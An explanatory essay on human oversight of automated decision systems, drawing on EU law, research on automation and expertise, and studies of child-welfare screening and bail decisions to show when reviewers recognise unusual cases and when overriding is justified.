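# Human judgement in overseeing automated decisions: recognising unusual cases and changed conditions

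## What a reviewer of automated decisions is asked to do

Human oversight of automated decisions means that a person checks what an automated system produces and steps in when it is wrong. Public authorities, hospitals, banks and employers use such systems to decide cases or recommend decisions. Some systems calculate statistical scores, some apply fixed rules written by a programmer, and others use artificial intelligence (AI). An *output* is whatever the system produces for a case, whether a decision, a recommendation, a score or a proposed action. A *reviewer* is a person who checks outputs and can change or stop them. An *override* is a reviewer's decision to set aside or replace the output in a single case.

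Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, list the hopes behind this arrangement. People may be better than a system at taking ethical considerations and social norms into account, and at judging single or unusual cases. A person and a system together may also decide better than either would alone. Whether these hopes are reasonable depends a good deal on the reviewer's tasks, which vary more than the word "oversight" suggests.

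### A benefits office

A public office that pays housing benefit might use a system that decides 10,000 claims a month and gets 200 of them, or 2 per cent, wrong. The system refuses some people who qualify and pays some who do not, and nobody knows in advance which decisions are wrong.

The office has ten officers to act as reviewers, each working twenty days a month. One way to use them is to have them review every case before the decision takes effect. An officer opens the file and confirms or overrides the system's proposed decision before any letter goes out. Each officer then has 50 claims to review in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, or nine minutes per claim, and on average one of the 50 proposed decisions is wrong.

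Alternatively, the system sends letters itself while an officer supervises. The officer watches a screen that shows totals and warnings, such as how many claims have been refused that day, how many are stuck, and whether a data feed has failed. The officer can pause the system or pull out a claim, but reads few files in full.

The office can also check afterwards, by re-examining a random sample of last month's decisions or the claims of people who appeal. A sample of 300 would contain about six wrong decisions. Officers then have time to ask for documents and think, but a claimant whom the system wrongly refused has already gone weeks without the money. Appeals also under-represent overpayments, because people seldom complain about being overpaid.

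The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) ranks oversight during operation as the most consequential kind, because a person can still intervene before an output takes effect. This makes it worth having but doesn't justify relying on it alone. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, argue that effective oversight often needs several layers at once. In their hospital example, a radiologist corrects the AI-generated report on one patient, a system designer watches for declining performance across many patients, and a compliance officer can act on patients' reports by ordering the developers to retrain the system.

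### An isolated error, an unusual case and a shift

Suppose the benefits system refuses three claims in the same week, all of them wrongly.

A cleaner earns 1,240 euros a month, but her payslip was creased and the scanning software recorded 7,240. Her circumstances are ordinary and the system has handled thousands of similar claims correctly, so this is an isolated error. An officer who compares the payslip with the recorded figure can correct the entry, approve the claim and go on to the next file.

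The system refuses a widow's claim because she has 60,000 euros in her bank account, far above the limit for savings. The money came from an insurer after her house burnt down, and builders are now replacing the house. The office's rules exempt money that a claimant holds for rebuilding a home, but the system has no field for that. Every figure in her file is accurate, so running the claim again would produce the same refusal. This is an *unusual case*, meaning that it differs from the cases on which the developers built the system, in a way that matters for the right decision. To get it right, an officer needs *outside information*, meaning facts that a reviewer can learn and the system does not use. Here the officer needs the insurer's letter, and then has to judge whether the exemption covers her.

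In the spring, the largest delivery firm in town switched from monthly wages to paying by the parcel. One of its couriers applied after his busiest month. The system estimates yearly income by multiplying the latest month's pay by twelve, which worked when nearly every claimant had a steady wage. The estimate put the courier over the income limit, so the system refused his claim. An officer can and should override the refusal, but hundreds of the courier's colleagues are now paid the same way. The new pay arrangement is a *shift*, a lasting change in the cases, or in how their features relate to outcomes, after the developers built the system. Somebody with authority over the system has to change the income estimate, or suspend it for such claims, and reopen the refusals already issued.

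From the file alone, these three claims look much the same, since each shows a refusal and a sum of money that is too high. Confusing them leads to quite different mistakes. An officer who treats the courier's claim as a one-off will override his refusal and each similar one they see, while identical refusals that nobody reviews will stand. An officer who takes the cleaner's badly scanned payslip as proof that the system has broken down, and has it stopped, will delay thousands of correct decisions.

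The form of review affects which problems people are likely to see. Suppose the change in couriers' pay adds 150 wrong refusals a month, raising the total from 200 to 350. An officer who checks 50 claims a day used to see one wrong output a day and now sees fewer than two, an increase that is hard for one person to notice. A monthly count of refusals grouped by employer would show it clearly, if somebody made one, but would never reveal the widow's case.

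The EDPS recommends that automated welfare systems detect claims that do not fit their criteria, for instance where income records conflict with declared income, alert an officer and, where necessary, hand the claim over. Such a handover is called *deferral*. The EDPS also lists the belief that systems will do this automatically among the flawed assumptions about oversight, because even a system that registers high uncertainty may carry on unless somebody has built in a mechanism for deferring. Even then, a check for conflicting records would not stop the refusal of the widow's claim, because her records do not conflict with anything.

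### What European law expects

The European Union has written the reviewer's job into law twice. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, in order to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. This applies to the benefits office's system if it counts as AI, because Annex III classes as high-risk the systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. According to European Commission guidance, a tool that only indicates which official should assess a claim is not in that category.

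Article 14(4) comes closest to a job description. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the reviewer must be in a position to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it, and to detect anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated output despite available evidence against it;
- interpret the output correctly;
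- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system through a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

A separate provision, Article 26(2), obliges the organisation that uses the system to give its reviewers the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Sterz and colleagues find the list in Article 14(4) rather haphazard because it mixes very concrete items, such as the stop button, with very vague ones, such as the duty to understand limitations. Automation bias is the only psychological effect on the list, although exhaustion and other biases matter too. They also point out that the list covers interpreting outputs but leaves out inputs. In the benefits office, an officer could correctly interpret the cleaner's refusal as based on high income and still never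 find the mistake without seeing the payslip.

These duties do not yet apply. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the standards that providers need in order to comply were late, and so were the national authorities. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, therefore postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety legislation in Annex I. It did not change the wording of Article 14. High-risk systems already in use before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes. So the benefits office could keep its present system, without significant changes, until that date before Article 14 applied to it.

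The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, already applies, whether or not a system uses AI. Article 22(1) covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, describes it as a general prohibition in practice, meaning that a person has to review the output before the decision becomes final. Article 22(2) makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and automation that EU or national law authorises. Under the contract and consent exceptions, Article 22(3) gives the people affected the right to obtain human intervention afterwards, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. A law that authorises automation, the exception a benefits office would probably need, has to provide its own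 suitable safeguards.

Whether Article 22 applies therefore depends largely on what "solely" means. Levitina cites guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities under which a decision falls outside Article 22 only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change it and considers information besides the output. An officer who confirms 50 proposals a day without opening the attachments would be very unlikely to qualify. The EDPS similarly considers a process to be in effect automated where a person accepts an output mainly because a system produced it. Its example is the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which Durham Constabulary in England introduced in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but in practice they frequently followed the tool.

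### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

Both laws rely on a person who can judge the case. The best-known reason to doubt that such a person will be available comes from "Ironies of Automation", a short paper older than either law. Lisanne Bainbridge, a cognitive psychologist who had studied the operators of industrial processes, published it in 1983. Bainbridge argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the operator with those that were too difficult to automate, along with the tiring job of watching the machine. Operators no longer do the ordinary work every day, so they lose the practice their skill depends on. When the machine fails, a person who is out of practice has to take over at the hardest moment. Bainbridge concluded that operators of automated plants need more training than their predecessors did.

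The argument applies fairly easily to the benefits office. Officers who used to decide claims themselves saw hundreds of ordinary ones and learned what rent, wages and savings usually look like together. The widow's bank balance would have struck them as odd for someone who had just moved into a small rented flat. A recruit who joins after automation lacks this experience. Reviewing every claim provides some practice, though reading a file with an answer attached differs from working out the answer. Supervising totals on a screen provides almost none. Bainbridge's paper presents an argument and does not measure how fast skill and attention decline, since that requires experiments.

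Sterz and colleagues, drawing on other critics, also find it ironic that organisations often buy a system because they expect it to decide better than their experts, and then appoint those same experts to catch its mistakes.

### When oversight is effective

A law that demands effective oversight needs some account of what "effective" means, and Sterz and colleagues offer one. They take the main purpose of oversight to be the reduction of risk. On their definition a reviewer is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

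- *Causal power*: the reviewer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. An override button does not count if the payment software ignores it.
- *Epistemic access*: the reviewer knows enough about the situation to see what to do and when. For the cleaner's claim this means being able to see the payslip.
- *Self-control*: the reviewer can choose a course of action and carry it through. Exhaustion undermines this, and so does work so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
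- *Fitting intentions*: the reviewer wants to reduce the risk. An officer whose bonus depends on clearing files quickly has a reason to want something else.

Sterz and colleagues define moral responsibility as the first three conditions together, so an effective reviewer is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. On this account, an officer is not responsible for missing the misread payslip if the officer's screen never displayed it. Most of Article 14(4) corresponds to the first three conditions, but fitting intentions have almost no counterpart in it. The definition deliberately leaves open how much power or knowledge is enough, because the answer differs between a factory robot and a university admissions office. It is most useful for finding out why a review has failed. Whether the review has improved anything is a separate question that requires a standard of comparison.

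One candidate is that the reviewed system should do better than the system alone. The EDPS adopts this when it defines "meaningful" oversight as involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions. The standard is harder to meet than it sounds. Call the share of wrong outputs that reviewers identify as wrong their *hit rate*, *h*, and the share of correct outputs that they take to be wrong their *false alarm rate*, *f*. Assume that officers override every output they think is wrong, that they always put a wrong output right, and that each false alarm turns a correct decision into a wrong one. The number of wrong decisions left each month is then

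200 × (1 − *h*) + 9,800 × *f*.

This total is below 200 only if *f* is less than *h*/49. Officers who catch 80 per cent of the errors and wrongly doubt 2 per cent of the correct outputs leave 40 errors uncorrected and create 196 new ones. The total is 236, which is more than the 200 errors the office would have had without their review. If they halve their false alarm rate to 1 per cent, the total falls to 138.

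The other possible standard is that the reviewed system should do no worse than the person alone. This makes sense from a claimant's point of view, since an officer would have decided the claim before automation. If officers working unaided got 400 claims in 10,000 wrong, even the result of 236 errors would meet this standard. If they got only 100 wrong, 138 errors would not, although that is fewer than the system makes without review. Which standard is more demanding therefore depends on whether the person or the system is better at the task alone. Gaube and colleagues use the word *synergy* only when person and system together outperform either alone, and treat it as the most ambitious of three aims. The other two are detecting the system's errors and taking over when it fails or reaches the limits of its competence.

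A reviewer can fail the second standard because the system's outputs mislead them. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in *Radiology* in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their experience.

Totals like these also count every error equally. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that measure, an officer who saves twenty families from eviction but makes forty small overpayments has done well, even though the number of errors has gone up. An average can also hide the opposite result. The office might make fewer errors than it used to across all 10,000 claims and still refuse the widow, whom an officer working from her file alone would probably have paid.

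## How people recognise that a case is unusual

The widow's refusal looks like any other refusal for excess savings, and most of those are correct. To catch it, an officer has to notice something odd in the file before knowing what it means. How likely the officer is to notice depends partly on what makes the claim odd and partly on what the officer has had a chance to learn.

### Four kinds of odd claim

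Some claims are unusual because they contain an extreme value. For example, a couple with nine children applies for help with a rent of 2,900 euros a month. The developers had data on very few households of eleven, so the system's estimate of a reasonable rent for this one is little better than a guess. A programmer could easily make the system flag such claims by having it compare each figure with its range in past claims.

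Other claims combine ordinary values in an unusual way. Suppose a 22-year-old student has a pension of 700 euros a month. The office has thousands of claimants in their twenties and thousands who draw pensions, but hardly anyone is in both groups. Checking his age and pension separately would find nothing unusual. The system could detect the combination only if somebody had built a check that examines several fields together, as automatic methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs are meant to do. The student receives an orphan's pension that stops when he graduates in June, but the system counts a pension as income for the whole year.

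Inputs can also be wrong or missing. The cleaner's misread payslip is an isolated error rather than an unusual case, but an officer notices it in the same way, because a figure doesn't fit. Missing data can be harder to spot. If the link to the tax office fails and the software enters zero for a partner's wages, the record describes a household with one earner, which is common. A system can detect a blank field or two records that conflict, but it can't tell a false zero from a true one without a second source.

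Finally, the form may have no field for the decisive fact, as with the widow's insurance money. A check for extreme values might flag her bank balance and lead an officer to review the file, but no check on the recorded data could find the exemption.

### Recognition step by step

The psychologist Gary Klein studied how fire commanders and other experienced people make decisions under pressure, and described the process in his recognition-primed decision model. In this model, an experienced person first recognises a situation as one of a familiar type. Based on the type, the person has expectations about which details matter, what will happen next, what they can hope to achieve and what people normally do. If the expectations hold, the person takes the normal action without comparing a list of options, though they may first briefly imagine how it would turn out. If something violates an expectation,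 the person looks for the reason, and may collect more facts or conclude that the situation belongs to a different type.

Klein's best-known example is a fire lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on what seemed to be an ordinary kitchen fire. The fire did not die down as it should have, and the living room was too hot and too quiet for a fire of that size. The lieutenant could not say what was wrong but ordered everyone out. The main fire was in the basement, and the floor collapsed soon after they left.

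An experienced officer might read the widow's file in much the same way. Her age, modest pension and recent move to a small flat suggest a familiar type of claimant, one with perhaps a few thousand euros in savings. But her bank statement shows a single deposit of 60,000 euros. The refusal would stand if the money came from an inheritance or a lottery win, so the officer checks who made the payment, sees the name of an insurance company, and asks her for the insurer's letter.

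The system's proposal can cut this process short by suggesting a familiar type, the claimant with too much in savings, for whom an officer would expect a balance of 60,000 euros. The details on the screen also matter. If the screen showed only the balance, without the date of the deposit or the name of the payer, an officer might wonder about the money but would have nothing to follow up.

### When intuition deserves trust

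The lieutenant correctly sensed that something was wrong, but people also have strong but worthless intuitions about share prices. Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist and Nobel laureate in economics, was known for his work on errors of intuition, so he and Klein approached the subject from opposite sides. In *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009), they set out to map their differences and largely agreed on two conditions for expert intuition.

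Kahneman and Klein describe two conditions for developing skilled intuition. The first is a regular environment, in which the cues a person can observe have a stable relationship with what happens later. The second is an adequate opportunity to learn those regularities through long practice and quick, clear feedback. A regular environment can still be uncertain. Poker players sometimes lose with good hands, but they can learn to play well because better play wins more often over time. Kahneman and Klein also warn that feeling sure is not a reliable sign of accuracy. An officer's strong feeling about a file is therefore weak evidence unless the officer's work has provided a way to learn when such feelings are right.

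Typical review jobs meet the two conditions to different degrees:

| Review job | Regularity of the cues | Feedback to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Checking proposed benefits decisions | High: wages, rents and savings usually go together in familiar ways | Some people appeal against wrong refusals; few report overpayments |
| Reading mammograms with AI suggestions | Fairly high | A biopsy can settle a suspicious finding within weeks; a missed cancer may surface years later, at another clinic |
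| Recommending release or detention before trial | Low: much depends on later events that nobody can foresee | Officers may hear of a new arrest after release; they never learn what a detained person would have done |
| Approving an AI agent's changes to software | High for common faults | Tests fail within minutes; a security hole may stay hidden for months |

In each of these jobs, reviewers learn much more about some of their mistakes than about others. A benefits officer could spend ten years approving overpayments and become more confident without getting any better at spotting them. The employer can improve this feedback by re-examining a random sample of approved claims and telling officers the results, but it cannot make people's behaviour before trial more regular.

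Sometimes it isn't clear what would count as good feedback. Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021) studied a child welfare agency in the American Midwest for eight months. In *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, they note that public agencies define outcomes poorly and inconsistently. A person's situation may also stabilise and destabilise several times, which makes it hard to say whether an intervention succeeded.

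Noticing an unusual case and deciding it well are separate skills. Practice with ordinary claims makes the widow's balance stand out to an officer, but it teaches the officer very little about how to treat insurance money for a burnt-down house, which may come up once in a career.

### A field test at a child welfare hotline

Researchers can seldom test how well people recognise unusual cases when the consequences are real and serious, because deliberately showing staff false scores would be unethical. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault accidentally showed staff false scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the county's records to see how staff had responded.

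Workers on the county's child welfare hotline take calls about possible neglect or maltreatment and decide whether to *screen in* each case, which means sending it for investigation, or to screen it out. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help them. The tool uses administrative data, including earlier welfare reports and criminal justice and behavioural health records. For each child, it estimates the probabilities of removal from the home and of another call to the hotline, and converts each into a score from 1 to 20. The worker sees only the highest score in the case. If any child's removal score is 18 or more, the tool also displays a "mandatory screen-in" flag, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to screen the case out.

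The fault was that the database queries supplying the tool's inputs sometimes returned zero when the true value was higher, so the tool could score a family with several earlier reports as if it had none. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the *shown score*, which the worker had seen at the time, with a *recalculated score* based on corrected inputs. Most shown scores were equal or close to the recalculated ones.

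Among cases displayed with a score between 11 and 15, workers screened in almost 60 per cent of those whose score was too low and about 30 per cent of the others. If they had followed the tool blindly, they would have screened in cases with the same displayed score at the same rate, whether or not that score was correct. Some cases lacked a flag that the recalculated score would have triggered. Workers screened these in about as often as correctly flagged cases, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

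Later outcomes suggest that many of these decisions were sound. Among investigated cases in the 11 to 15 band, more than half of those whose score was too low received services, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

Workers were less successful with scores that were too high, which they treated much like correct ones except at the top of the scale. They screened in 66 per cent of all cases with a mandatory flag and 57 per cent of those flagged by mistake.

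The tool still seems to have influenced which cases workers screened in. They screened in about 45 per cent of cases both before and after its introduction, but among cases whose recalculated score warranted a flag, the share rose from 58 to 71 per cent.

### How far the Allegheny evidence goes

The same three researchers, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, later reanalysed the data with regression models that allowed for the month, the individual worker and the type of allegation. Their longer paper, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2022), covers 10,946 calls from after the tool was introduced. The score shown was too low in 53 per cent of them, too high in 24 per cent and exactly right in 22 per cent.

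The main difficulty is that the fault affected only families with a history, because turning a count into zero changes nothing when the true count is zero. These families may have been at higher risk in ways that even the recalculated score missed, and workers may have responded to that risk without suspecting the score. Fogliato and colleagues therefore conclude that the workers clearly used information besides the score, but that the screening decisions alone cannot show how much automation bias remained.

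The evidence on mistaken flags is thin because the reanalysis contained only 41 of them. The 57 per cent rate therefore has a margin of error of roughly 15 percentage points, and the difference from 66 per cent could be due to chance. The reanalysis also compared wrongly flagged cases with similar cases that had no flag. Workers tended to screen in the flagged cases more often, and the resulting investigations tended to lead to services less often. Neither difference was statistically significant by the researchers' standard, but together they are weak evidence that workers resisted some mistaken flags and followed others.

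A correct score can also still lead to a wrong decision. Nobody knows what an investigation would have found in the cases that workers screened out. Comparisons of the workers' accuracy with the tool's have also been unreliable. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, had first found the tool alone more accurate than workers using it, by 51.0 to 46.5 per cent. After the county supplied a corrected dataset, the figures were 48.4 per cent for the tool and 50.4 per cent for the workers, and the researchers no longer draw a conclusion either way. Other evidence, such as field experiments, is needed to establish whether overrides improve outcomes. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in child protection that compares workers' decisions with and without a risk tool.

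The study also does not measure how often workers recognised a wrong score, because it records their decisions and not whether they thought a score was wrong. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, report that the fault lasted until February 2019 and that the workers did not know about it. They still made up for many of its effects, case by case, for two and a half years.

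De-Arteaga and colleagues suspected that having learned the job before the tool arrived helped workers. Cheng and Chouldechova tested this by comparing 11 senior workers, each with at least 300 cases before the tool and 300 after, with 16 who started later and 49 temporary staff. They found no evidence that experience affected how well workers compensated for wrong scores. With only 11 senior workers, the study could have missed a modest difference. The order of the work may also have helped the newcomers, because they had to take the call and enter the case details before they saw a score, and so kept practising the ordinary task.

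### What the workers could see

Unlike the tool, the workers could open the records that held the correct values, and they had heard the call. Researchers later spent about 37 hours at the office observing and interviewing nine call workers and four supervisors. Their findings show how much difference hearing the call made.

In one case the score seemed high mainly because the records included the child's father. The worker knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child, and the office overrode the tool. In another the score was low, but the caller described worrying behaviour by a visiting relative. No database recorded the visit, and the workers screened the case in. Workers also learned to recognise what they called retaliation reports, in which parents fighting over custody repeatedly report each other. Each report can raise the score, even if the child is not in danger. GroupLens'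 *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) describes a worker who dismissed a prison term from ten years earlier as irrelevant to the present situation.

These examples are all outside information, mostly about causes. The tool counts earlier reports, while a worker can ask why people made them. Since 2018 the tool has also considered the type of allegation, but only as a broad category such as "neglect" or "parent/child conflict".

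The workers' habits also fit rather well with Klein's model, in which people look for a reason when something violates their expectations. After researching a family, some workers bet with each other on the score. When a case in which they saw nothing alarming scored 19, they talked it over with colleagues.

The workers' expectations of the tool were sometimes wrong. The county had told them little about the tool's inputs because it feared they would manipulate those inputs. Many believed that every additional person on a report raised the score, although additional children lower it slightly. One worker told the researchers that allegations had no effect on the score, then entered new ones and saw it rise. A surprising score can therefore mean that the case is unusual, that an input is wrong, or that the worker has misunderstood the tool.

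De-Arteaga and colleagues consider whether showing workers the inputs would have helped. Workers might have spotted the false zeros, or might have trusted the display and stopped opening the original records. Experiments with apartment prices have tested how such displays affect people's ability to catch a wrong prediction.

### Seeing a special case where there is none

Almost every file contains something unusual. A retired trapeze artist with a normal pension and rent is a rare claimant, but the same rules apply to her and the system will probably decide her claim correctly.

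Because unusual cases are rare, even careful officers will often be wrong when they judge a claim to be unusual. Suppose that 100 of the benefits office's 10,000 monthly claims are unusual. Officers notice 80 of these, but they also mistake 5 per cent of the 9,900 ordinary claims, or 495, for unusual ones. Only 80 of the 575 claims they think are unusual, or 14 per cent, actually are. Officers who suspect that a claim is unusual therefore have good reason to open the attachments or telephone the claimant, but not to override the automated decision straight away.

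In *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) shows how reviewers come to make exceptions without good grounds. Riley interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial services across the United States, most of them in Virginia. Officers there use a statistical tool that recommends release or detention before trial, and can override the recommendation if they give the court a written reason.

One officer described a person charged with arson who had no criminal record. The tool recommended release, but the officer wanted to add a supervised plan because the situation was unusual and there was no history to go on. Arson may well be rare enough to justify some caution. The missing history is a weaker reason, since everyone arrested for the first time lacks one.

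Other officers recommended detention for people accused of rape or child sexual abuse because of how a release would look, or because they feared blame if the person offended again. These officers had not found anything about the defendant that the tool left out. Virginia's system already combines the type of charge with the risk score in its recommendation, so an officer who overrides it because of the charge counts the charge twice.

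Exceptions can also favour some groups over others. Riley cites research in which judges' overrides more often favoured white defendants. In Allegheny, by contrast, workers' departures from the tool narrowed the gap between Black children and others. Fogliato and colleagues calculated that the tool alone, screening in the same total number of cases, would have selected 66 per cent of those involving Black children and 51 per cent of the rest, while the workers screened in 62 and 53 per cent. Findings differ on whether introducing the tool changed the gap compared with earlier practice. Fogliato and colleagues found no effect, while Rittenhouse (2026) found that it reduced disparities between Black and white children in screening and removals from the home.

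Virginia tries to limit unjustified exceptions by telling officers to override no more than 15 per cent of recommendations. Riley accepts that officers' judgement can be useful when a defendant combines characteristics that were rare in the data used to build the tool. The cap applies equally to these overrides and to those made for the sake of appearances. Some officers avoid the cap by describing the special circumstances to the court in writing without recording a formal override.

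## When outside information justifies overriding the system

An officer who notices that a claim is odd has a reason to look further, and then has to decide whether the evidence they find is strong enough to justify overriding the system's output. Psychologists have argued about that decision since the 1950s, and economists have more recently measured how well people make it.

### The professor with the broken leg

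The standard example comes from a 1957 paper by the clinical psychologist Paul Meehl, "When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?" Meehl imagined a formula that predicts a certain professor will very likely go to the cinema tonight. If somebody then learns that the professor has just broken a leg, no sensible person would keep trusting the formula.

Meehl pointed to four features that make this override safe:

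- A broken leg is an objective fact that anyone can check.
- Its connection with staying at home is almost perfect, and rests on so much experience that nobody disputes it.
- Its effect hardly depends on anything else about the person. A broken leg keeps shy and sociable professors at home alike.
- The prediction needs no doubtful theory.

Meehl contrasted the professor with a patient called Jones, whose clinician wants to set aside a statistical prediction because of an interpretation of Jones's personality. The clinician may be right, but a colleague might interpret the same material differently, and nobody has tallied the outcomes of patients with this supposed trait. The trait may also matter only in combination with others, and the theory behind it is disputable.

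The widow's claim is much closer to the professor's case, because an officer can telephone the insurer to confirm the payment and the exemption is in the office's own rules. An officer who thinks another claimant "seems the type to hide savings" is in the position of Jones's clinician. Most of what reviewers learn lies between these extremes, so they need a way to judge how much weight to give a fact.

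### How strong a new fact has to be

Suppose the formula gives Jones a 0.75 chance of success in treatment. Out of every four patients like him, three succeed and one fails, so the odds of success are 3 to 1. When the clinician learns something new about Jones, the odds become

3 × (share of successes with this feature) ÷ (share of failures with this feature).

To make failure the better bet, the feature has to be more than three times as common among failures as among successes.

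Suppose that of 400 patients with Jones's score, 300 succeed and 100 fail. A clinician notices a hostile manner in 40 of the failures and 60 of the successes. Hostility is a real warning sign, since it is twice as common among failures (40 per cent against 20). But 60 of the 100 hostile patients succeed, so a clinician who predicts failure for all of them will be wrong more often than the formula, which predicts success. If hostility instead appeared in 60 failures and 30 successes, it would be six times as common among failures. Two thirds of the hostile patients would then fail, and overriding the formula would be right.

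The comparison has to be among patients with the same score. If the formula already uses the number of earlier hospital stays, and hostile patients tend to have had more of them, the 0.75 already reflects part of the warning. A clinician who then applies the full warning counts that part twice, as the pretrial officers in Virginia did with the charge when they overrode a recommendation because of it.

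Even odds are the right threshold only if both mistakes are equally bad. A clinic might offer a cheap and harmless treatment to anyone with at least a one in five chance of success, or odds of 1 to 4. It would be justified in withholding the treatment from Jones only if Jones had a feature more than twelve times as common among failures as among successes. For a risky treatment worth trying only at odds of 3 to 2 or better, a feature more than twice as common among failures would be enough. In general, the required ratio is the odds before the new fact divided by the odds at which the decision should change.

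In the benefits office, the odds that any one output is right are 49 to 1. Even if hunches that an output is wrong are sixteen times as common with wrong outputs as with correct ones, a hunch lowers those odds only to about 3 to 1. The insurer's letter is stronger evidence, because hardly anyone whom the system correctly refuses for excess savings could produce a letter showing that the money is for rebuilding a burnt-down home.

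Reviewers rarely know such ratios, but they can still ask how often the same detail appears in files the system decided correctly. It is easy to forget to ask this when a detail seems to explain everything.

### Clinical and statistical prediction

In *clinical prediction*, a person combines the information in their head, while in *statistical prediction* a formula combines it. The distinction doesn't depend on where the information comes from, so a formula can include a doctor's rating of a biopsy.

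*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) reports that nearly 140 studies had compared formulas with human judgement, and that formulas did at least as well in all but a handful. When the formula and the person had exactly the same information, the formula was almost always more accurate. This is unsurprising because a formula, unlike a tired person, weighs the same facts in the same way every time.

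Studies in which the person had more information than the formula are more relevant to overriding. In one, interviewers in Pennsylvania rated the prospects of prisoners due for parole. A year after release, none of the ratings had a correlation above 0.06 with how the parolees had behaved, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A formula using only the offence, the number of convictions and the number of prison rule violations reached 0.22. That is also weak, but the interviewers had all this information as well as the interview.

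In one intensive care study, a specialist who had examined the patients predicted more accurately than the APACHE-II scoring system. But its successor, APACHE-III, outperformed doctors' judgements of whether patients would survive to leave hospital. *Judgmental Versus Statistical Prediction* proposes that such results are mixed because the relative accuracy of people and models depends on how much contextual information there is and whether both have it.

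Robyn Dawes tested the value of extra information in selecting graduate students in psychology at the University of Oregon. He had found that a cut-off based on grades and test scores could have removed 55 per cent of the applicants whom the committee of professors rejected, without removing anyone it accepted. The next year he told the committee that it would see only applicants above the cut-off, but secretly included those below it who had some particular strength that the numbers missed. Nobody noticed, and none of these applicants got ratings high enough to have a chance of admission. For each of them, someone above the cut-off had a comparable strength. The strengths were real information from outside the rule, but they did not identify applicants whom the rule had placed too low. Because the test measured the committee's opinion, it does not show how those applicants would have done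 as students.

Dawes and colleagues also describe experiments in which people saw a formula's answer and could change it, as a reviewer can. In one, people picked the winners of a baseball award, knowing that the candidate from the higher-placed team had won 70 per cent of the time. Those who knew a lot about baseball did worse than those who knew little, apparently because they followed the rule less often, and on average neither group did as well as the rule alone. Dawes and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had tried this in only a few settings; larger studies of real decisions came later.

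### Ninety per cent of bail judges

American bail judges decide whether a defendant goes home or stays in jail until trial. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who see a statistical risk score with a recommendation and can override it. They found that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and 10 per cent did better.

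The 2023 working paper covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The law directs these judges to release most defendants while minimising misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ends. The algorithm recommends detention for about 16 per cent of defendants. Judges overrode 54 per cent of those recommendations and 12 per cent of the recommendations to release.

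Judges differ in how lenient they are, and a strict judge could have a low misconduct rate just by releasing very few people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 per cent of defendants, they compared that judge's misconduct rate with the rate from releasing the 80 per cent with the lowest scores. A judge who agreed with the algorithm about who was riskier, but preferred to release more people, would have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm, so any difference comes from choosing different people.

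The comparison depends on how often the lowest-scoring defendants would have committed misconduct if all of them had been released. Nobody can observe this, because judges detained some of them. The court's rota solves most of this problem by assigning cases to judges almost at random, so judges who work similar shifts see similar defendants. Among defendants below a given score, some judges released nearly everyone and others noticeably fewer. The researchers drew a line through the judges' release and misconduct rates and extended it to a release rate of 100 per cent to estimate the misconduct rate for the whole group, including those whom judges detained. They repeated this for a range of scores.

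On average, the judges' decisions raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points compared with the algorithm, an increase of about 15 per cent. An estimated 69 per cent of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same share of defendants at random. The judges detained 17 per cent of defendants, but the misconduct rate among those they released was 15.9 per cent, higher than the estimated 14.7 per cent if everybody had been released.

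The 69 per cent estimate has a margin of error of about 28 percentage points either way, and the 90 per cent estimate has one of about 12, so the share of judges who beat the algorithm could be anywhere from close to zero to above a fifth. But the differences between judges seem to last. Among 54 judges with enough cases, those who did worse than the algorithm in the first half of their cases tended to do so again in the second.

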